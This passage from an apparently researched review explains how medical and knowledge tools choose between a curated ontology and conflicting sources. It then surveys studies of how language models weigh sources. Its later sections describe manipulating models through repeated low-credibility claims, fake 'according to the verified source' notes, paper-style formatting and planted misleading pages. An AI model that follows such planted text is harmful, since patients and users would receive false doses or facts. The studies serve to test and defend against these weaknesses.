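The checks missed most errors of meaning. The curated, data-derived and hidden-name ontologies caught none of 245 planted changes, such as asking for a minimum instead of a maximum. Two annotators examined 64 real wrong answers that no checker had flagged. They agreed that 21 had followed the wrong path through the graph and 13 had used the wrong filter or scope. A structural rule can't catch a query about the wrong group of proteins if every term in the query is valid, just as it can't catch a correct adult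 dose given for a child.

A language model that read the question, query, results and answer did better at detection, flagging 40.3% of wrong answers and 16.2% of correct ones. But when the answering models retried after its flags, they fixed 40 wrong answers and made 83 correct ones wrong, compared with 28 and 5 after the curated ontology's flags. A more accurate detector can therefore make a tool worse if a flag automatically triggers a retry, and it may be better to show the flag to a person.

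The model-written ontologies cost less than a dollar each, but their quality varied between drafts by the same model, and varied more between models. Ontologies by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B flagged about 60% of correct queries, compared with 10% for Claude's. A designer can test any ontology by running it over statements known to be correct and counting the flags before using it to overrule anything.

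## Rules that give the curated source precedence

When a tool finds two claims that really conflict, it needs a rule for choosing between them. Under an ontology-first rule, the curated entry prevails. The tool's developers still have to decide when an entry is too old to take precedence and what to do with overruled claims.

### The rule, step by step

The rule has no standard form. A workable version takes the question, the facts of the case and the claims that the search returned. Each claim carries its date, its scope (the patients, place and units it applies to) and its source tier. A hospital might rank its own drug database first, then national guidelines, peer-reviewed papers, other web pages and finally model memory. The program then works through these steps:

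1. Take the claims from the highest tier that address the question.
2. Discard any claim that its publisher has withdrawn or replaced, and any whose scope doesn't cover the case.
3. If a claim remains, use it as the answer. Claims from lower tiers that contradict it lose, however many there are.
4. If no claim remains, move down one tier and repeat. After the last permitted tier, decline to answer.
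5. Decide what to do with each losing claim, and record it.

If two claims in the same tier remain after step 2 and contradict each other, this version does not determine which one to use. The designer has to add another criterion, such as date, or have the tool show both.

The scope test in step 2 matters most, because without it the database's adult dose could take precedence over a paper's correct dose for a child. The entry must also address the question. If the database lists no upper limit for a drug, it doesn't contradict a paper that proposes one.

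When a claim conflicts with the curated source and loses, the program can drop it, show it as dissent, or send it to a curator. Dropping it suits a claim from an anonymous web page. Showing it tells the clinician that a credible source disagrees, but leaves the clinician to resolve the conflict and they may have only a minute to do so. Sending it to a curator is the only option that can improve the database. A tool can combine these options, for example by showing a paper to the clinician and also adding it to the curator's queue.

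### An invented dose limit

Suppose that in December 2026 a doctor asks for the maximum daily dose of drug X for a 70-year-old. The drug, the sources and all the figures are made up. The tool finds three claims:

- The hospital's curated database gives 40 mg for adults. The pharmacists last reviewed the entry in March 2023 and were due to review it again by March 2026.
- A clinic's web page from 2025 gives 80 mg for adults.
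- A peer-reviewed paper from 2026 advises no more than 20 mg for people over 65, because higher doses disturbed their heart rhythm.

Under *strict precedence*, the program confirms that the database entry has not been withdrawn and that the 70-year-old patient counts as an adult, then answers 40 mg. It drops the web page, shows the paper as dissent and alerts a curator. This avoids the 80 mg dose, but 40 mg is still twice the safe dose given in the paper. If the program didn't show the paper, the doctor would have no reason to question the answer.

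Under *precedence with an expiry date*, the entry fails the validity test because its review is nine months overdue. The program moves down to the papers and answers 20 mg. This apparent improvement depends on the search having found the paper. Without the paper, the program would have moved on to the web page and answered 80 mg, even though nothing about the drug had changed when the review date passed.

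An expired entry should therefore no longer overrule other claims, but the next available claim should not automatically replace it. In this case the tool would report that the 40 mg limit is overdue for review and that a newer paper advises 20 mg for older patients, and refer the doctor to a pharmacist.

### A weighted score

A designer can also give up the idea that one tier always prevails and add up the evidence for each claim. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cite What You Explore*, do this for the links in a medical knowledge graph. Their system, BAR, predicts whether a patient leaving hospital will later receive a new diagnosis, such as heart failure or sepsis, and cites the links behind the prediction. The graph combines 20 biomedical resources, some written by experts and some computed from data. Each link *e* gets a support score:

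$$s(e) = 0.4 \min\left(1, \frac{n}{3}\right) + 0.6\, t$$

Here *n* is the number of curated resources that contain the link. The text term *t* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the names of the two linked things are to sentences in the three best-matching PubMed abstracts. BAR discards links that score below 0.3.

A link that appears in no curated resource passes if its text term reaches 0.5, since 0.6 × 0.5 meets the threshold of 0.3. A link with no support in the literature needs a curated term of 0.75. Each curated resource adds a third to that term, so the link must appear in three, as two bring the score only to 0.27. In the finished graphs, 91.4% of links appear in two or fewer curated resources, so most would not pass on curation alone.

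This is far from strict precedence. A link with no curated source and a text term of 0.9 scores 0.54, while one with three curated sources and no text support scores 0.40. For a single curated source to outrank any amount of text support, the weight *w* on curated sources would have to exceed 0.75, so that *w*/3 > 1 − *w*.

The text term also measures similarity, not agreement. An abstract reporting that a drug does *not* cause kidney failure mentions both the drug and the condition, so it could raise the score of a link stating that it does.

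Chen and colleagues did not design the score for choosing between doses, but applying it to drug X shows how a weighted rule can behave. Suppose the text term measures how closely each source's wording matches the doctor's question. The database entry is a terse table row, and the web page is written in everyday sentences:

| Claim | Curated resources | Text term (invented) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
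| Database, 40 mg | 1 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Web page, 80 mg | 0 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Paper, 20 mg | 0 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

All three claims pass the threshold, and the most dangerous one ranks first. The patient's dose would depend on the curated weight, a setting the doctor never sees. If that weight were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the scores would be 0.36, 0.32 and 0.28, and the database's claim would rank first.

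BAR did well at its own task of predicting later diagnoses. Chen and colleagues tested it on two large sets of hospital records, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, for eight diseases over periods of 30, 90 and 365 days. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when the patients with the highest predicted risk are the ones who later get the diagnosis.

| | Prediction, MIMIC-III | Prediction, MIMIC-IV | Relevant citations, MIMIC-III | Relevant citations, MIMIC-IV |
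|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model using hospital records only | 11.4% | 11.0% | – | – |
| Best rival using a knowledge graph | 16.2% | 15.9% | 59.0% | 56.6% |
| BAR | 19.5% | 18.7% | 77.1% | 73.6% |

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether each citation was relevant to the patient's risk. A relevant citation can still be wrong, and they acknowledge that they have not tested whether BAR's full reasoning is medically correct.

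These results are weak evidence about the 0.4 and 0.6 weights, because the other graph-based methods in the table searched the same filtered graph. A separate test that varied the weights is more informative. Prediction performance changed little over moderate values, the share of relevant citations peaked at a curated weight of 0.4, and both fell when either term had most of the weight. This is some evidence against relying on curation alone, at least for prediction, where leaving out a useful link can make results worse. For a dose limit, including a bad claim is usually worse than leaving out a useful one.

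Chen and colleagues also replaced half of the links offered to BAR on MIMIC-IV with irrelevant ones. The prediction score fell from 18.7% to 16.3%, and the share of relevant citations fell from 74% to 50%. BAR fell back from the graph to the hospital record alone in 34% of cases, up from 20%. But the irrelevant links came from the filtered graph, so they had already passed the support test. The experiment therefore doesn't show how false claims from the web, the main reason for having a precedence rule, would affect the score.

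### Preferred repairs

Database researchers studied conflicting facts long before language models. *Prioritized Repairing and Consistent Query Answering in Relational Databases* (Staworko, Chomicki and Marcinkowski, 2009) starts with a database that violates its own constraints, such as "each drug has one maximum dose". A *conflict* is a smallest set of facts that together violate a constraint. A *repair* is a largest possible set of facts that violates none.

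If we assume the three limits for drug X apply to the same patient, any two of them conflict. There are therefore three repairs, each keeping one limit. The method uses repairs only for reasoning and deletes nothing, so a rejected fact stays in the database and can be accepted later if the priorities change.

Bienvenu and Bourgaux (2020), in *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases*, describe three ways to answer a question from several repairs:

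- The usual way accepts an answer only if it holds in every repair. No single limit does, but "the maximum is no higher than 80 mg" holds in all three.
- A more cautious way uses only the facts that all repairs share. The three repairs share none, so the tool couldn't even state that the maximum is no higher than 80 mg.
- The boldest way accepts anything that holds in at least one repair, so the tool could give any of the three limits.

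Priorities narrow the choice. The designer states that one fact outranks another, for instance because its source is more reliable or its date more recent. If the database entry outranks both the paper and the web page, only the 40 mg repair remains. Staworko and colleagues prove that their main definition of a preferred repair, called global optimality, has these properties as long as the priorities don't run in a circle:

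- At least one preferred repair always exists.
- Adding priorities never brings back a repair that earlier ones excluded.
- With no priorities, every repair stays in play.
- If the priorities settle every conflict, exactly one repair remains.

These properties make the tool easier to audit, because an inspector who has the facts and the priorities can work out what it should have concluded. They don't make the conclusion true, because a complete ranking produces a single answer even if the designer ranked the sources badly.

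Priorities compare single facts, but a repair is a set of facts, so the result also depends on how "preferred" is defined. Staworko and colleagues illustrate this with a staff database. In one version, Mary manages IT for $40,000 and Ken manages PR for $50,000. In the other, Mary manages PR for $50,000 and Ken manages IT for $60,000. The user prefers the record with the higher salary for each person, assuming that managers who change departments don't take pay cuts.

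Global optimality excludes the lower-paid version because each of its records has a better replacement. Pareto optimality excludes a version only if a single new record outranks all the records being replaced. Mary's new record outranks her old one but not Ken's, so both versions survive under Pareto optimality, and a cautious program can't determine who manages IT. Theoretical work still uses both definitions and a third, as in *Using ASP(Q) to Handle Inconsistent Prioritized Data* (2026).

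Under either definition, the known methods for finding what holds in every preferred repair can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the database. Bienvenu and Bourgaux offer a faster substitute, the grounded repair, which contains only facts that belong to every Pareto-optimal repair. It can miss answers that hold in every preferred repair, but it never adds one that doesn't. The computing time hardly matters for a few conflicting limits on one drug, but it would for a question that covers a whole knowledge graph.

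### Conflicting preferences and fixed rules

Ranking thousands of pairs of conflicting facts by hand is impractical. Bienvenu, Bourgaux and colleagues (2025), in *A Rule-Based Approach to Specifying Preferences over Conflicting Facts*, let users write general rules instead, such as "prefer the more recent fact". They point out that two sensible rules can clash. For drug X, a rule that prefers the trusted source ranks the 2023 database entry above the 2026 paper, while a rule that prefers the newer source ranks the paper first.

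They give each rule a level of importance and then remove the circles, using one of four methods they define. If trust is on level 1 and date on level 2, all four methods keep the database entry on top. If both rules are on the same level, every preference in the example belongs to a circle, so all four methods discard every preference. The tool then treats the three limits as equally acceptable again, even though its designer asked for sources that are both trusted and recent. A designer who wants the curated source to prevail therefore has to rank trust above date explicitly.

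Where the designer stores the curated limit also affects whether other evidence can overrule it. Bienvenu and Bourgaux treat the ontology as trusted and assume that errors are in the data. If the designer writes "no dose of drug X above 40 mg" into the ontology as a rule, a fact that contradicts it can't appear in any repair, whatever its priority. If the designer instead stores the limit as a high-priority fact, a safety warning with a higher priority can still overrule it. Dose limits change, so they are better stored as facts. The ontology can keep rules that evidence won't overturn, such as that a dose is a positive quantity.

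### Letting users contest a recommendation

When a result comes from a ranking of sources, a doctor who disagrees with it has little to argue with. Argumentation methods list the considerations for and against each option, so the doctor can object to a particular consideration. These methods are closely related to repairs. Bienvenu and Bourgaux prove that Pareto-optimal repairs match the stable extensions of argumentation theory, which are sets of arguments that don't attack each other and together defeat every argument left out.

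Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, built a system called ArgEval on this idea. A language model goes through the guidelines in advance and lists the treatment options. For each option it writes arguments for and against, and gives each argument a score from 0 to 1 and a condition, such as the patient's age. When a case arrives, the model extracts the patient's details, and an ordinary program keeps the arguments whose conditions the patient meets. Arguments on the same side combine as follows:

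$$F(v_1, \ldots, v_n) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - v_i)$$

If *S* is the combined strength of the supporting arguments and *A* that of the opposing ones, an option that starts at *v*₀ ends at:

$$\sigma = \begin{cases} v_0 + (1 - v_0)(S - A) & \text{if } S \geq A \\ v_0 - v_0 (A - S) & \text{if } S < A \end{cases}$$

Suppose an option starts at 0.5 and has supporting arguments of 0.6 and 0.5, which combine to 0.8, and one opposing argument of 0.7. The option ends at 0.55, slightly in favor. If a doctor persuades the maintainers that the opposing argument should score 0.9, the option falls to 0.45. The arithmetic is fixed, so anyone can see which argument changed the result.

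Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor, using four clinical guidelines, nine treatments and 360 invented patients. They took the correct answers from rules that an oncologist reviewed and helped to write. The best version of ArgEval matched 88.2% of these answers, compared with 87.8% for the better of two language models asked directly. But ArgEval's results ranged from 44.3% to 88.2% depending on its settings and model, since a mistake in the shared arguments affects every patient.

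The same sharing lets one correction help many patients. Dejl and colleagues took a version that matched 80.1% of the answers and examined one patient for whom it had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. They adjusted the scores of the arguments about one radiotherapy schedule and clarified two descriptions that the model used to recognize when surgery is unsafe. After these changes, it matched 87.8% of the answers across all 360 patients.

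This demonstration is promising, but it covers a single case that the researchers picked and corrected themselves. The measure is also lenient. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", one from 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe recommended" and one from 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended". If the boundaries count as matches, a system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would be marked right every time. A separate measure of how well ArgEval ranked the treatments also improved after the corrections, from 0.965 to 0.978, which is somewhat reassuring.

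A mistaken correction would spread just as widely, so in a tool with a curated base, a doctor's objection should need a curator's approval before it affects other doctors' patients.

### Enforcing the rule in the prompt, before generation or afterwards

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, distinguish between using an ontology to control what a model receives, how it works and what it produces. They argue that business systems mostly control the input, so a model can receive perfect context and still break the rules in its answer. This is true of their own platform, where checking answers against the ontology is only proposed so far. These are also the three main places where a designer can enforce a precedence rule.

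The easiest place to put the rule is *the prompt*. The program supplies all the claims with their tiers and adds an instruction to follow the curated entry if they conflict. The model can explain the disagreement in its answer, but the rule works only to the extent that the model follows it. In 1,800 runs with three models, Tuan and Sanyal found that putting ontology content in the prompt improved the accuracy of business metrics. The benefit was about twice as large in Vietnamese-language domains, where the models had weaker prior knowledge. This shows that models use curated content they are given, but not that they follow it when another source contradicts it.

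In *filtering before generation*, ordinary code applies the precedence steps and gives the model only the surviving claim. For drug X, the model that writes the answer never receives the 80 mg page or any instructions hidden in it, though it may still have learned the 80 mg figure in training. Filtering turns every mistake in conflict detection into missing evidence, and it hides real dissent unless the program adds a note about it. If a language model extracted the claims, that model has already processed the untrusted page.

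*Checking afterwards* catches errors from any origin, including the model's memory. Monti, Kutz and colleagues outline one way to do this in *Improving the Accuracy of Black-Box Language Models with Ontologies* (2024). A program translates the model's answer into logic, and a reasoner tests whether it is consistent with the ontology. If it isn't, the program finds a smallest set of statements that contradict each other, translates the set into English and sends the model an objection. For drug X, the objection might begin "But the maximum dose is 40 mg".

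Monti and colleagues present this as a roadmap and report no tests. They worried that 2024 models handled logic and negation too poorly to respond sensibly, which is less of a concern with current models. Translating prose into logic is still a problem, as it was for Xie and Du, and a consistency check passes any answer about something the ontology doesn't cover. Sending the objection back for another attempt can also do harm, as some retries did in the UniProt experiments.

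For a hard limit, it seems best to have the program copy "40 mg" from the database into the answer, let the model write only the explanation around it, and then scan the explanation for any other dose. This prevents the model from changing the number, but it only works for facts that fit in a database field. Advice about when to stop a drug usually needs sentences, so the designer has to rely on the prompt and a later check.

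### Objections to precedence

The best argument for precedence is accountability. If the tool gives a 40 mg limit, the hospital can find out who approved it and when, and correct it in one place. With a weighted score, the same answer might come from a database row, three abstracts and a similarity measure, and nobody has approved the combination. Precedence also resists bad web text. A seller who publishes fifty pages recommending 80 mg can't override the database, although those pages could still matter where the database has no entry.

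The same resistance protects the database's own mistakes. If the pharmacists had typed 400 mg instead of 40 mg, strict precedence would overrule every correct source, and the tool would give the wrong limit every time. Experts do make such mistakes, as UniProt's faulty rule about decimal numbers shows. The system should therefore keep the claims it overrules and count them. If several independent, credible sources contradict one entry, a curator should examine it soon. The count has to exclude anonymous web pages, or the seller with fifty pages could fill the curator's review queue.

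A related objection is that new evidence often takes years to reach a guideline, and strict precedence keeps the older advice in force until it does. Expiry dates limit how long that advice lasts, but someone has to review the entries. A base the size of Conservation Evidence, with 3,890 actions, would need about 25 reviews a week to cover them all in three years. If the curators fall behind, entries that are still correct will expire, and users may learn to ignore the warning. It would make more sense to review drug doses more often than facts that rarely change.

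Three years is also too long to wait for news that a drug is dangerous. A *safety-alert override* therefore ranks official warnings above the curated base. If a medicines regulator lowers the limit for drug X to 20 mg, the tool applies the new limit at once and asks a curator to confirm it. The 2026 paper alone would not trigger the override, because a single study can be wrong. For sacituzumab govitecan, an override linked to US approvals could have flagged the European recommendation before the urology association removed it.

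The override should accept alerts only from a feed that the tool can authenticate, since otherwise anyone could bypass the curators by publishing a fake warning. Even a warning that recommends a lower dose should prompt a check by a pharmacist, because too little of an antibiotic or an epilepsy drug can also harm a patient. A rule that lets any credible source lower a dose but none raise it is therefore too simple.

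The objection hardest to answer is that precedence can hide disagreement among experts. American and French specialists recommend different scans for acute stroke, both for good reasons. If the curated base contains only one side's advice, a system that gives it precedence will present that advice as settled and treat the other side's as an error. Expiry dates don't help, because neither recommendation is out of date.

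When two societies disagree, the curators have to record the disagreement. An entry can name the societies and explain why they differ, and the tool then gives precedence to that description. In the theory of repairs, this corresponds to leaving the two recommendations unranked, so that a cautious program outputs only what they have in common. This works only if the curators know about the disagreement and are willing to publish it, and a committee that has spent months reaching a consensus may not want to.

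Strict precedence is easiest to defend for facts that one body is clearly responsible for and that have a single correct value at any given time, such as a hospital's dose limits or the legal conditions on a herbicide label. For treatment choices that depend on judgment, the answer should give the curated recommendation first, followed immediately by credible dissenting views.

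## Whether models follow the source ranking they are given

A precedence rule in the prompt works only if the language model applies it. Most tests of whether models do this don't give them an explicit ranking. They name the source of each passage and measure which passage the model follows, so they show how models rank sources by default and what can overturn that ranking.

### Source preferences on invented facts

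Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They invented the facts so that no model could answer from memory, and the sources so that no real publisher's reputation could affect the result. They started with 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities, and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or a budget, to produce 7,440 pairs of conflicting records. They attributed the records to four kinds of source: government agencies, newspapers, private persons, and social media accounts with names like @GrantedMortal7505.

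The model received both records as tables and had to choose answer A or B. Schuster and colleagues measured how far naming the sources changed that choice:

$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C)$$

*C* is the prompt without sources, and *C′* is the same prompt with one source named for table A and another for table B. *P* is the model's probability for answer A divided by its total probability for answers A and B.

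Suppose the tables give different opening years for a museum. Without sources, a model gives table A's year a probability of 52%. When the prompt attributes table A to a city registry and table B to a social media account, the probability rises to 77%. The source preference is this increase, 25 percentage points in favor of the registry. A rise from 20% to 45% would give the same source preference, but the model would still choose table B's year. Models also tend to favor a table because of its position, so Schuster and colleagues ran every pair in both orders.

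All 13 models gave more weight to a claim with a named source than to one marked as having none. When both claims had sources, the models' combined ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media accounts below them. Eleven of the 13 ranked both agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts. The models also gave more weight to newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

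Some newer commercial models seem to have a similar ranking. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) had eight models choose between kinds of source. Seven put government and regulatory sources first, and none put peer-reviewed research first. A designer who wants a new trial to outrank an official web page would therefore be working against most models' default.

A model's description of how it ranks sources doesn't reliably match how it uses them. Schuster and colleagues compared the two for 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 139 of them, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's behavior but stronger, and in 38 it was in the opposite direction. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favor accounts with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to those with many followers in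 practice. A better check is to put conflicting passages in the prompt and see which one the answer uses.

The models also rarely declined to choose. In a further test, Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", which would have been reasonable given how little information the models had. With sources named, nine of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 13%.

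### Repetition can reverse the ranking

Schuster and colleagues then set a government source against social media and repeated the social media claim in three ways. The table shows how much each kind of repetition shifted the models' average preference, compared with a single social media source.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from one account | 30.0 points |
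| The same table twice, from two accounts | 33.9 points |
| One table, with two accounts named on it | 6.2 points |

In both settings where the table appeared twice, all the models preferred the social media claim to the government's. They hardly distinguished between a second copy from the same source and one from a second source, though only a second source is a fair reason to take a claim more seriously. When two accounts shared a single table, the models still preferred the government source, so most of the effect came from the repeated text.

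A tool can therefore reduce the problem by merging identical claims into one, with all their sources listed, before they reach the model. Schuster and colleagues concede that removing duplicates would have been enough in their experiment but point out that real collections are harder to clean. Web pages that copy a claim usually reword it. According to *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), rewording doesn't weaken the effect much. As the number of documents opposing a model's initial answer grew, paraphrases of the same evidence changed the answer more often than distinct documents did. To merge paraphrases, the tool has to extract and match claims as it does when detecting conflicts, and it will make the same errors.

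Instructions helped less. Schuster and colleagues told the models to identify the sources behind each option, assess their credibility and not let simple repetition influence the choice. This moved the models back towards their original ranking, but in most cases did not restore it.

Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models they tested, so that when a table appeared twice, it gave the same answers the original model gave when the table appeared once. They used newspapers and private persons as the sources in training, and government and social media sources in testing. The results below are for this training combined with a prompt to consider credibility.

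| | Preference for government, before | After | Effect of repetition, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against a claim with no source | 29.6 | 21.5 | 45.9 | 9.6 |
| Government against social media | 3.4 | 9.1 | 33.2 | 7.2 |

The first row shows the headline reduction of 79%. In the second, the model began with almost no preference for government over social media, so even a small effect could reverse that preference. After training, repetition would leave the government source only about two points ahead. That is much better than being 30 points behind, but a hospital could hardly rely on such a small lead.

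These experiments provide little evidence of how large the effect is in a tool running on a current frontier model. The models had to choose between two answers without reasoning first, the conflicting facts were equally plausible, and the largest model had 72 billion parameters. Repetition also seems to affect some models more than others. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), which used a simulated social media feed, found that repetition, the quality being rated and the choice of model together explained only 6.4% of the variation in ratings. But a developer can easily test any tool for the effect by duplicating a low-ranked passage in the prompt and checking whether the answer changes.

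### Real websites and the look of authority

Invented sources make the ranking easy to apply, because a name like "Civil Registry" shows what kind of source it is. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) used 132 real news sites that outside raters had scored for reliability. The researchers asked 13 models, the newest being GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a named site gave a certain figure, which might be right or wrong, and asked again.

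The models barely distinguished between reliable and unreliable sites. When Ashkinaze and colleagues compared two sites on the same question with the same degree of error, the more reliable site changed the answer more in only 51% or 52% of cases, against 50% expected by chance. The size of the change correlated weakly with a site's popularity (0.07) and even more weakly with its reliability (0.03). Larger and newer models were better at moving towards the truth, but no better at favoring reliable sites.

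This test and Schuster and colleagues' probably measure different abilities, which would explain why their results seem to conflict. A model can tell a ministry from a social media account by name, but to tell a careful news site from a careless one, it has to remember something about each. Ashkinaze and colleagues also had the models rate each site before revising their answers. These ratings correlated moderately with the outside scores (0.41). The size of the revisions correlated at 0.46 with the models' own ratings, but at only 0.09 with the outside scores. So the models had an imperfect idea of which sites were reliable and made only partial use of it. A tool that labels each passage with its tier makes up for the models' imperfect knowledge, but a model can still underuse the label.

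*AuthorityBench* (2026) tests whether models recognize authoritative sources, but it measures authority by PageRank, a score based on the links pointing to a page. Popularity of this kind is a poor substitute for a source tier, because a well-promoted supplement shop could also score well.

A document's format also affects whether models accept its conclusions. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) planted misleading material for systems that search the web in many steps and write a report. On average, the systems adopted the false conclusion 61.0% of the time when it came from a high-authority source and 46.2% when it came from a low-authority one. Format made a bigger difference, with adoption rates of 61.0% for false conclusions presented as papers, 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for posts. Anyone can format a page as a paper, so the tool should assign the tier from its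 own records rather than let the model infer it from the text.

Statistics that look rigorous have a similar effect, even when they are impossible. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one version, a source supported its estimate with a sample of 2,400 and a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, when about 3.5 points would be normal for a sample that size. The models nearly always spotted the problem when asked to review that claim alone, but they seldom questioned it in the discussion. Across three such scenarios, impossible statistics gave a source about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones did.

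Pradhan and Goley conclude that telling models to check statistics produces blanket scepticism, because it also reduces trust in valid figures. Their results for Claude Opus 4.5 are a little more hopeful. On a scale where 1 means following the source completely, an instruction to verify the numbers cut the model's reliance on impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.43, but its reliance on valid ones only from 0.68 to 0.63. The two reductions were about equal for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a designer would have to test the instruction on the model in use.

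### When the labelled source is wrong

Following the highest-ranked source, as the designer intends, does harm if that source is wrong. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, took trivia questions that a model answered correctly and added a note: "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was wrong. Seven of the eight models tested switched to X on between 45% and 88% of these questions. In the five open-weight models, the "verified" note changed the most answers and a hedged suggestion of X changed the fewest.

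They also compared the note with a user who claimed to be an expert and was "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. The last two columns of the table come from a separate comparison on 1,024 questions.

| | Correct answers changed by the "verified" note | Rise in wrong answers: verified source | Rise in wrong answers: expert user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | 79.6 points | 0.8 points |
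| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | 79.3 points | 20.8 points |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | 78.1 points | 15.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 34.5 points | −3.1 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | −0.1 points | −1.4 points |

Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 resisted the user almost completely but still followed the source. Developers have trained models not to agree with whatever a user says, and that training evidently doesn't carry over to documents. Gemini-3.1-Pro's result shows that the weakness isn't inevitable, although the scoring program could read only about 77% of its answers.

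A low score on this test isn't enough to show that a model would be useful in a tool built on a curated base, because a model that ignored every source would score zero. In one experiment, Kumar and Chopra altered the internal state of open-weight models to weaken the effect of the note. The share of Qwen3.5's answers that followed the wrong source fell from 42.7% to 5.2%. They didn't test whether the altered model could still benefit from a correct source, and they recommend that future tests measure both resistance to wrong sources and use of correct ones.

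Whether a model benefits from following a source ranking depends on how accurate the top-ranked source is. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly by itself. If it always follows a curated base that is right on 980, it answers 80 more correctly. If someone puts the same label on a collection that is right on only 850, and the model always follows that collection instead, it answers 50 fewer correctly.

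Models show the same deference to professional sources in medical tests. *ROUNDS* (2026) gave seven models all the evidence on a case and then suggested a wrong diagnosis. On one set of cases, final accuracy averaged 61.0% when the suggestion came from a lay person and 34.1% when it came from a clinician. On another set, MedQA, this gap was 20 to 38 points for models specialized in medicine and 5 to 15 points for general-purpose models. A study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which Reuters reported in *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), found that errors in realistic discharge notes misled 20 models more often than errors in social media conversations did.

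The evidence on whether warning labels help is mixed. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that models sharply discounted a misleading answer when it was attributed to a patient, but not when it was attributed to an authority or unattributed. This suggests that models may rely on an unlabelled passage nearly as much as an official one, so labelling weak sources could matter more than labelling strong ones. However, the patient-attributed questions also differed in content, which may explain part of the gap.

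In a small experiment in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026), an explicit warning made Claude Opus 5 reject correct records without protecting it from false ones. The model had to report an item's color code or abstain, and its only information was a record that was sometimes false. It repeated the false code in 14 of 24 trials with a plain record, and in 15 of 24 when extra fields marked the record "unchecked" and added cautions. With correct records, the extra fields cut correct answers from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12. These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions, and when Bronder repeated the test with plain records four days later, the model repeated the false code in only 7 of 24 trials.

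Bronder also ran a version in which the model could look up the code in a reliable source. The model did so in all 144 trials and got every answer right. If this result holds outside one artificial task, a tool should not only attach a warning to a doubtful claim but also let the model check the claim against the curated base.

### Retrieved text against model memory

A retrieved passage can also conflict with the model's memory, even when the tool supplies only one source. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) names two errors that can result. *Prior bias* is sticking to a wrong memory when the document is right, and *context bias* is following a wrong document when the memory is right.

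In one study, researchers wrote 1,294 questions from sources such as news articles and drug reference pages, then altered the answers in the documents by varying amounts. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults. The reference page gave 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the page.

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
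| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (reference) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

The model rejected the absurd 300 mg but accepted 45 mg, which is 50% above the reference dose. More generally, the further a document's figure was from the model's own answer, the less often the model used it. This tendency helps against large typing errors, but it doesn't catch a plausible wrong dose, which a doctor is also more likely to miss.

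When the document was right and a model's answer from memory was wrong, the six models used the document's answer 79% to 90% of the time. When the document was wrong and the answer from memory was right, they still used the document's answer between 31% (Claude Opus) and 63% (GPT-3.5) of the time. The paper's summary puts this second figure at over 60%, but only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 were that high.

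More recent models still tend to follow the document. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Many of the subjects were obscure, so the models may have had no firm knowledge of them. But even for the most popular third, four of the five models tested followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time.

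The models were less likely to follow the false sentence if they had already answered the question. When Jeripity Venkata had them answer first and then presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed, Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. In this version, all five models were more likely to keep their answer if it was about a well-known subject. The order of steps in a tool can therefore affect which source the model follows. For instance, if a tool has the model draft an answer before searching, the model may be slightly less likely to correct the draft to match a curated record.

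Explicit instructions had a much larger effect. The models followed the document nearly every time when told to answer only from it, but they still followed it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. This is mostly good for an ontology-first tool, since a model that receives one curated record and a clear instruction will probably use the record. However, leaving out a bad passage is more dependable than instructing the model to disregard it.

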